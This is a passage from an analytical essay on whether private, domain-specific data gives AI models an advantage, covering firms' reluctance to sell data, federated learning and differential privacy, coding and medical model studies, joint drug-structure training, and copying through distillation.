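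A camera records what people do more reliably than what they notice. If a nurse glances at a patient and calls a doctor, the recording shows the call but not necessarily the change in breathing that prompted it. A model might work out the connection from enough examples, but asking the nurse would be quicker.

Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. The 300 years also depend on the whole world working together to collect the data quickly. Davidson thinks the bigger uncertainty is whether organisations will refuse.

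### Why firms refuse

Firms have an obvious reason to refuse to let AI developers train on their data, because a developer can sell the resulting model to their rivals. Davidson calls refusal "the strong default today", and notes that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

IFP adds that data is awkward to sell because the buyer gets a copy and can then compete with the seller for the next sale. Google's agreement with Spirit partly allows this, since Google may pass the de-identified data to others who accept the same privacy terms. One commentator quoted by PPC Land thought Mercor should have outbid Google and sold the archive to three to five AI labs.

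Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in July that AI labs were taking companies' know-how (Nolan, 2026). *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) compares these companies to media companies that gave up control of their online advertising space two decades ago. Nadella and Chavez both have commercial interests, since Microsoft sells AI services to these companies and Chavez is an investor. Still, their warnings show that the fear extends beyond files to ways of working.

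Privacy is another reason. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the flight attendants in court, told WIRED it was "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out that Google itself, when resisting orders to share search data with rivals, has argued that data is nearly impossible to anonymise properly.

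Employees may also object to the sale of company data, and they seldom share in the proceeds. When a startup closes, the money from its data typically goes to senior creditors and investors. Spirit's flight attendants were still waiting for holiday and sick pay when the airline put their emails up for sale. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa says no US federal law bans such sales, and she thinks employers should need workers' express consent.

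Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a bill in Washington state would prohibit employers from selling workplace records, even after removing personal details. Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that European law is already stricter, in that a company that had no right to sell its customers' records does not gain one by going bankrupt.

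### Whether a better offer would change their minds

One of Davidson's two replies to the argument from competition is that an AI company could pay enough for the data. Suppose a manufacturer expects its private process data to bring in $50 million of future profit, and an AI company could earn $200 million by training on it. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. Davidson suggests that the AI company could pay in its own shares.

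Prices in 2026 are far below this. A firm that makes $5 million a year would be foolish to risk its position for a one-time fee of $1.8 million. But Davidson's claim is about a time when AI is far more capable and the data is therefore worth far more, so today's prices do not refute it.

A stronger objection is that owners may hold out for more money. Suppose an AI company would gain $200 million from a model that needs data from five firms, each of which would lose $20 million by selling. The firms' losses total $100 million, so a deal could benefit everyone. But each firm knows that the model is useless without its data. If each demands $50 million, the total price is $250 million and the company won't buy. Davidson acknowledges this risk and adds that some chief executives will refuse any price because they want to keep running their own business.

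If any three of the five would do, the bargaining favors the buyer. The firms have to undercut one another, and if one refuses to sell, its rivals' data may already have taught the model most of what it was protecting. Owners' bargaining power therefore depends on how similar their data is. Ten accounting firms probably have much the same experience of month-end closes, so no single firm could delay a sale for long. The only hospital that treats a particular disease is in a much stronger position.

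Davidson finds the other reply more convincing, which is that the AI company could fine-tune a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, but a model would now have the knowledge as well as its staff. This suits facts such as a customer's discount, because no other firm needs them.

Learning from a single firm's data works badly for rare events. In the earlier example of month-end closes with 10,000 kinds of oddity, one firm's records over ten years would contain only about 12 oddities. If 1,000 such firms pooled their records, a model could learn from about 7,000 of the kinds. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower without pooling. For rare events, the difference could be very large.

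An exclusive deal also requires the firm to trust the AI company not to use the data elsewhere, and employees may resist training their own replacement. The Washington bill would cover these deals too, because it is meant to stop employers from using workers' messages to train internal models as well as from selling them. Davidson doubts that legal barriers will matter much, and argues that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will find it hard not to follow. That is plausible for freight or advertising, but much less so for public hospitals, courts and tax offices, which hold a great deal of the missing data and have few competitors.

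### Training on data that stays with its owner

Some technical methods would let a developer use a firm's data without receiving it. Retrieval is the simplest, since the firm's documents can stay on its own system and nothing in them passes to other customers. For the same reason, retrieval does not improve coverage of rare cases for anyone else.

Federated learning goes further, by training one model on data in many places:

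1. The developer sends each hospital a copy of the model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records.
3. The hospitals send back the changes to the model's numbers, but not the records.
4. The developer averages the changes, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and repeats the process.

Suppose training on one hospital's 1,000 records would raise one of a model's parameters by 0.4, and training on another hospital's 3,000 records would lower it by 0.1. The average change, weighted by the number of records, is an increase of 0.025. The developer never sees a patient's file, but someone with access to each hospital's changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of its data.

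IFP describes several ways to prevent that. Hospitals can train inside secure enclaves, which are sections of a chip that even the computer's operator cannot read. They can use homomorphic encryption, which lets the developer combine the changes while they are still encrypted. Or they can add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result.

Differential privacy conflicts with learning rare cases. In its basic form, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose a model that has never seen a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If ε is 1 and the birthday appears in one record, training can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 365, or 0.7%. If the birthday appears in five records, the maximum is about 41%,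 and with six there is no effective limit.

This limit is desirable for birthdays, but it also applies to an unusual drug reaction in a single patient's file. The model could learn about the reaction only if several patients had it, which is a reason to pool records from many hospitals.

IFP's own proposal, attribution-based control, is broader. Owners would decide which of a model's answers their data may support, users would choose which sources to rely on, and owners would be paid each time their data contributed to an answer. This answers the objection that a seller loses control of data once a buyer has a copy. The proposal would be easier to apply to a fact from one firm's documents than to a skill learned from thousands of firms, because it would be hard to tell which firms had contributed to a particular answer.

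IFP's evidence that this can work comes from separate components. RETRO and ATLAS, two models that look up text in a database, matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. This shows that a model can keep much of its knowledge in a separate store, but not that rival firms would put their own records there. IFP also likens the extra computation needed for the privacy methods to that of ordinary web encryption. That is hard to believe of homomorphic encryption, which is usually thousands of times slower than normal computation. It would be practical only for a small part of the work, such as combining the hospitals' changes. IFP asks the US government to fund a programme to put the components together and test them.

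## What domain data adds to a general model

If an AI system's competence depends on what its training data covers, a company that trains a model on records nobody else has should get a better system for its field than any general model. Some tests support this prediction and others contradict it. The result depends largely on whether the extra data contains anything the general model has not already seen.

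### Software and accounting

Programmers do a huge amount of their work in public. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts more than a billion commits (saved changes) a year in GitHub's public repositories, and 500 million merged pull requests. But when a manager questions an accountant's draft entry, the record of the correction stays in the company's files.

Scores in different fields are hard to compare, because they depend on how hard the test's makers decided to make each test. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gave 61 models a large set of medical tests. The same models averaged 83% on the easiest test, which covers public health, and 24% on the hardest, which covers expert clinical reasoning. Coding models are now good enough that many developers use them at work, while the best model in Mercor's accounting test met little more than half of the marking criteria.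 This seems to match the difference in available data between the two fields, but a gap of that size could come from the choice of tasks alone.

Software also has advantages besides data. Code is easier to check than a set of accounts, and AI companies employ thousands of programmers who use the companies' products and notice the faults, so no one has to hire an expert to find them. The companies also have a commercial reason to automate programming, their largest cost after computing power.

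DePue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to carefully chosen training text, custom reinforcement learning tasks and dedicated research teams. Both companies started with much the same public internet, so web coverage can't explain the difference. But he credits both the data and the attention of good researchers, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

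A cleaner test would change only the data, not the task or the method of checking. Code completion and drug discovery both come close to this, because each has public and private data.

### Three ways to add a field's data

| Method | What it mainly supplies | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Facts, such as a customer's discount | Finding and reading the right documents for every question |
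| Fine-tuning | Skills and habits, such as carrying a discrepancy through to the final entry | Prepared examples, computing power, and repeating the work for each new base model |
| Learning from use | Skills in situations where the model now fails | A product with many users, and the labour of cleaning and anonymising their data |

Retrieval suits facts that change. When a firm revises its price list, it replaces one document and the model can use the new prices at once. Documents can also teach some skills, as a tool's manual does, but a ledger doesn't explain how to investigate a discrepancy in it. Having the records was not enough for the models in Mercor's test.

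Fine-tuning can add facts too, although small models need dozens of exposures to store one reliably. It does not always improve how a model handles what it already knows. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The researchers examined the models' internal components and concluded that fine-tuning had put too much weight on those that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising what the model knew. This comparison covers only one pair of small models, so it does not show that fine-tuning usually has this effect.

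One reason to expect overconfidence, according to Von Werra, is that the people who write example answers don't know which facts a particular model has learned. Even if they include examples of declining to answer, the model learns only to decline at a certain rate in certain situations, whether or not it has learned the fact. He thinks reinforcement learning may be able to correct this, because it trains the model on its own answers.

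### Learning from programmers' corrections

Learning from use is the newest of the three methods, and Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, tested it on a large scale. They worked with CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The method turns their ordinary work into training examples:

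1. The model receives the code before and after the cursor and suggests what should go in the gap.
2. The programmer accepts the suggestion, edits it or ignores it, and carries on working.
3. Software tracks the gap until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Whatever is in the gap by then counts as the right answer.
4. A second language model cuts this answer down to the piece the programmer needed at the moment of the suggestion. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal details.
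5. The developers fine-tune the original model to produce that piece from the original surroundings.

The model had about 7 billion parameters and had already received extra training on 500 billion tokens of code. Dong and colleagues then used 50,000 examples from the programmers' work. Over five months, as they improved the process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

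That rise overstates the improvement in the code, because a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. In some of the training examples, the right answer was to leave the gap empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. If the original model had withheld 28 of every 100 suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen from 25.7% to 35.7% without any improvement in the code. The share of all code that came from the model is harder to raise this way, and it grew only from 35.2% to 38.3%. The figures also compare different months, so changes in the programmers' projects may explain part of the rise.

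Dong and colleagues then gave the model to programmers outside the company. Acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, and the model's share of the code rose from 36.1% to 40.6%. Memorised facts about Tencent's own projects could not explain these gains, because they are of no use to outsiders. Training on Tencent's private data had probably given the model more general habits, such as how much code to suggest at a time.

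Dong and colleagues also found that scores generally improved as they increased the training data from 30,000 to 200,000 Python programming examples, with no sign of levelling off. But the scores measured how closely the model's text resembled what programmers had written, not whether the code worked.

This method suits code because programmers correct suggestions quickly and their corrections stay in the file. Even so, as Dong and colleagues point out, the code a programmer leaves may be a quick fix she means to replace. An accountant who changes a suggested entry would leave a similar record. But if a doctor overrides a suggested diagnosis, the record shows only that she disagreed, and it may take months to learn whether she was right.

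### Specialised models against general ones

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It did better on financial tasks than open general models of similar size. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* reported that GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, beat BloombergGPT on several public tests. GPT-4 was probably trained with far more computing power, so the result shows that scale can outweigh domain data, though the domain data may still have been useful.

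Medicine has the best recent comparisons. Warner and colleagues calculated a win rate for each model, which reflects how often it did better than the others across 19 tests with checkable answers:

| Medical model | Win rate | General model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 (32B) | 0.552 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.559 |
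| Baichuan-M3 (235B) | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparisons, because Google made each MedGemma model by giving the corresponding Gemma model further medical training. That training added 4 to 6 points, while moving from the smaller Gemma to the larger one added 14 points with no medical training.

The third row shows how quickly a specialised model can lose its lead. Baichuan-M2 beat the general model it came from, Qwen2.5 32B, by 5 points. A newer general model of about the same size then narrowly overtook it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's general model, had the highest win rate, 0.663.

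Specialised models did better on open-ended tasks such as answering patients' questions, where other language models graded the answers. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B, and Baichuan-M2 beat the newer general model by 6 points. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to do a task, since answering a worried patient well takes more than knowing the facts.

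Other tests had similar results. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than the general models they came from. But Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score of the models compared. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could judge the quality of biomedical papers. In its paired comparisons, the only statistically significant difference favoured a general model.

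One result favours specialised models more clearly. *MEDSYN* (2026) tests whether models can reach a final diagnosis from several kinds of evidence. On heart and lung cases, medical models averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for commercial general models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times the size of the medical ones. *MEDSYN* suggests that medical training teaches models to read patterns such as heart-monitor traces. That is plausible, but this was one of eight specialties tested, so the four-point lead over commercial models could be luck.

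Specialised models may be most useful where a large model is too expensive or a hospital wants to run the model on its own computers. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) gave 7-billion-parameter models further training on German medical text. One family of them then won about 3.5 times as many head-to-head comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter general model as it had before. It may still have won fewer than half, since a rise from 10% to 35% would be a 3.5-fold increase. The training also made the models wordier and caused them to mix languages.

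The German text came from FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages. A general model's training data could have included the same pages, so the extra training mostly changed the proportion of medical text in the training data. Comparisons like this are weak tests of the argument about proprietary data, which concerns material that general models have never been trained on.

### Private structures from five drug companies

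Drug discovery is a better test. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to predict the shape the two form together. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 learned to do this mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures that scientists have determined by experiment. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or investigational drug. Drug companies have many more but keep them secret.

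AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open model, on more than 20,000 of their private structures. They used federated learning, which let each company keep its data to itself. If all the private structures count as drug-relevant, they raised the supply of such structures from about 10,600 to more than 30,000.

The companies then tested the model on 1,056 private structures they had kept out of training. It succeeded more often than the best public model they tried, by 10 percentage points at placing the drug molecule accurately and by 11 points at predicting the contact between drug and protein. It also beat every model that a single company had fine-tuned on its own structures.

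This result is the best evidence here that private data itself improves predictions. Every model's predictions were checked against measured structures in the same way, so ease of checking can't explain the gain. The comparison with single-company models also used the same starting model, so a better design can't explain the gain over those models.

Each company contributed several thousand structures, so the joint model had both more examples and a wider range of them, and the gain could have come from either. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the gain may be smaller for a company working on quite different proteins. The figures come from Apheris, which organised the project and sells the technology behind it.

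An older consortium of ten drug companies used federated learning to predict how molecules behave from their chemical structure. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) cites an improvement of 12%. In both projects, companies gained from one another's data, but two projects with different tasks are too few to predict what pooling would do elsewhere.

The computing cost was modest. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the five companies used 80 specialised chips for nearly a month. At $2 per chip per hour, the price Warner and colleagues assume for the same type, that comes to about $115,000. Coordination was probably harder. The companies had to agree on a common format for structures they had recorded differently, without seeing one another's files, and each had to approve the software under its own security rules.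 They also had to synchronise their training. If one company took 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round, the others would spend more than three hours waiting over 500 rounds.

Pooling could not supply data that none of the companies had. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that proteins in a living cell vibrate and move among water and ions, which laboratory snapshots of crystallised proteins don't capture. A model trained on every crystal structure in every company's archive could still have little information about that movement.

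### A general model that outdid doctors

The most serious counterexample comes from medicine, where hospitals hold most of the working records. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

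Most earlier medical AI systems received all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how MAI-DxO first decides what to ask about the patient's history, then which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that a language model plays a panel of doctors, including one who tracks the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading one, and one who questions the cost of each test. A second language model holds the full case and reveals only what the panel asks for.

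This arrangement involves no medical fine-tuning, and the general model supplies most of the ability. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel did reduce the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. The 2026 results also depended heavily on the underlying model, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scoring highest (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*).

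Memorised answers probably don't explain the result. In the 2025 version, Microsoft's researchers set aside the latest 56 cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on those as on the rest.

The study contradicts DePue's suggestion that medical tasks lag behind software because of a lack of data, at least for diagnosis from a written case. But it is compatible with the idea that a model's competence depends on what its training data covers, because doctors publish a great deal about rare diseases. Journals print cases because they are unusual, so a disease that a family doctor sees once in a career may have hundreds of published reports. An event can therefore be rare in a doctor's work without being rare in a model's training data, but no similar literature exists for the oddities of a month-end close.

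### What published cases leave out

The *New England Journal* cases don't represent the patients a doctor usually sees. None of the patients in them was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Such false alarms matter a great deal when most patients have nothing seriously wrong. Suppose a disease affects one in 1,000 people who come in with a headache, and a system detects 90% of those cases but also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of everyone else. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each person who has the disease, and fewer than 2% of its positive diagnoses would be right.

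The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice, but they are still simulations. The simulated patient is unusually cooperative. In one of the 2025 cases, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about it directly, the simulated patient admitted it, and the diagnosis cost $795. With a simple prompt, the same model ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the answer wrong. The panel's question was good, but a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser. The model that holds the case details also makes up a plausible result if the panel orders a test that the original doctors never ran.

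Published cases also leave out the local facts that determine what a doctor can do. She may need to know which scanner is free tonight, how long the laboratory takes at weekends, and whether the patient's insurer will pay for a test. These are arbitrary facts in the sense used earlier, and the medical literature does not contain them. A hospital could supply many of them through retrieval.

The doctors in the study were generalists working alone. In practice they would refer many of these patients to specialists, whom the study did not include. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

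### Whether rivals can copy the advantage

A company that gains an advantage from private data may not keep it for long, because rivals can use distillation to copy what its model has learned. Von Werra recounts that OpenAI spent a lot of time and money teaching ChatGPT to hold a conversation, but soon after its release, people were sharing collections of its chats and other developers were training on them. Companies later hid their models' step-by-step reasoning to prevent copying, but rivals still extracted some of it with clever prompts.

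From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* argues that the first company to collect data on an obscure business process makes the work easier for everyone after it. The hard part is finding out what to record and how to use it, and others can learn much of this from the finished product. The essay quotes the investor Martin Casado, who says each additional piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger.

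DePue, by contrast, expects frontier models to diverge. He thinks they have been so similar mainly because their developers trained them on largely the same internet data.

Warner and colleagues' results offer some support both to the view that the leading models are converging and to the view that they are diverging. On the medical tests with checkable answers, the best models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were within 4 points of one another, and an open Chinese model, GLM 4.7, was less than a point behind Anthropic's. On the open-ended tests, OpenAI's best model scored 0.639, Anthropic's 0.500 and Google's 0.471. These wider gaps may partly reflect how the tests were run, because an OpenAI model was among the judges in nearly all the open-ended tests and may have preferred answers like its own. Anthropic's model also ran without extended reasoning. A single set of results cannot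 show whether the gaps are growing.

Distillation works better for skills than for private facts. A rival could copy a model's skill at closing the books by giving it thousands of invented month-end closes and training on its solutions. But to learn that a particular freight company bills six weeks late, the rival would have to ask the model about that company, and the model would have to reveal the fact. Facts that a model looks up through retrieval are safer still, because they aren't stored in the model and a rival can't extract them without access to the documents.

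Distillation also requires access to the model. The five drug companies own the joint model's parameters and do not have to let anyone else use it. Von Werra allows for this exception when he predicts that models will converge, so his prediction conflicts with DePue's mainly over models that companies sell to the public. Each drug company also gave up the exclusive benefit of its structures, which it now shares with four competitors.

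A company might also stay ahead by collecting new data faster than rivals can copy what it already has. Dong and colleagues think that learning from use creates a "strategic moat", because a better model attracts more users, who supply more corrections. But judging by their own figures, a rival could probably gather similar data quickly. Each CodeBuddy user makes about 273 requests a day. If only one request in 100 produced a usable example, a rival with 1,000 programmers could collect 50,000 examples in about 18 days. The drug companies' structures are much harder to replace because they come from decades of laboratory work. A competitor who wanted the same coverage would have to repeat the experiments or persuade the owners to share their data.
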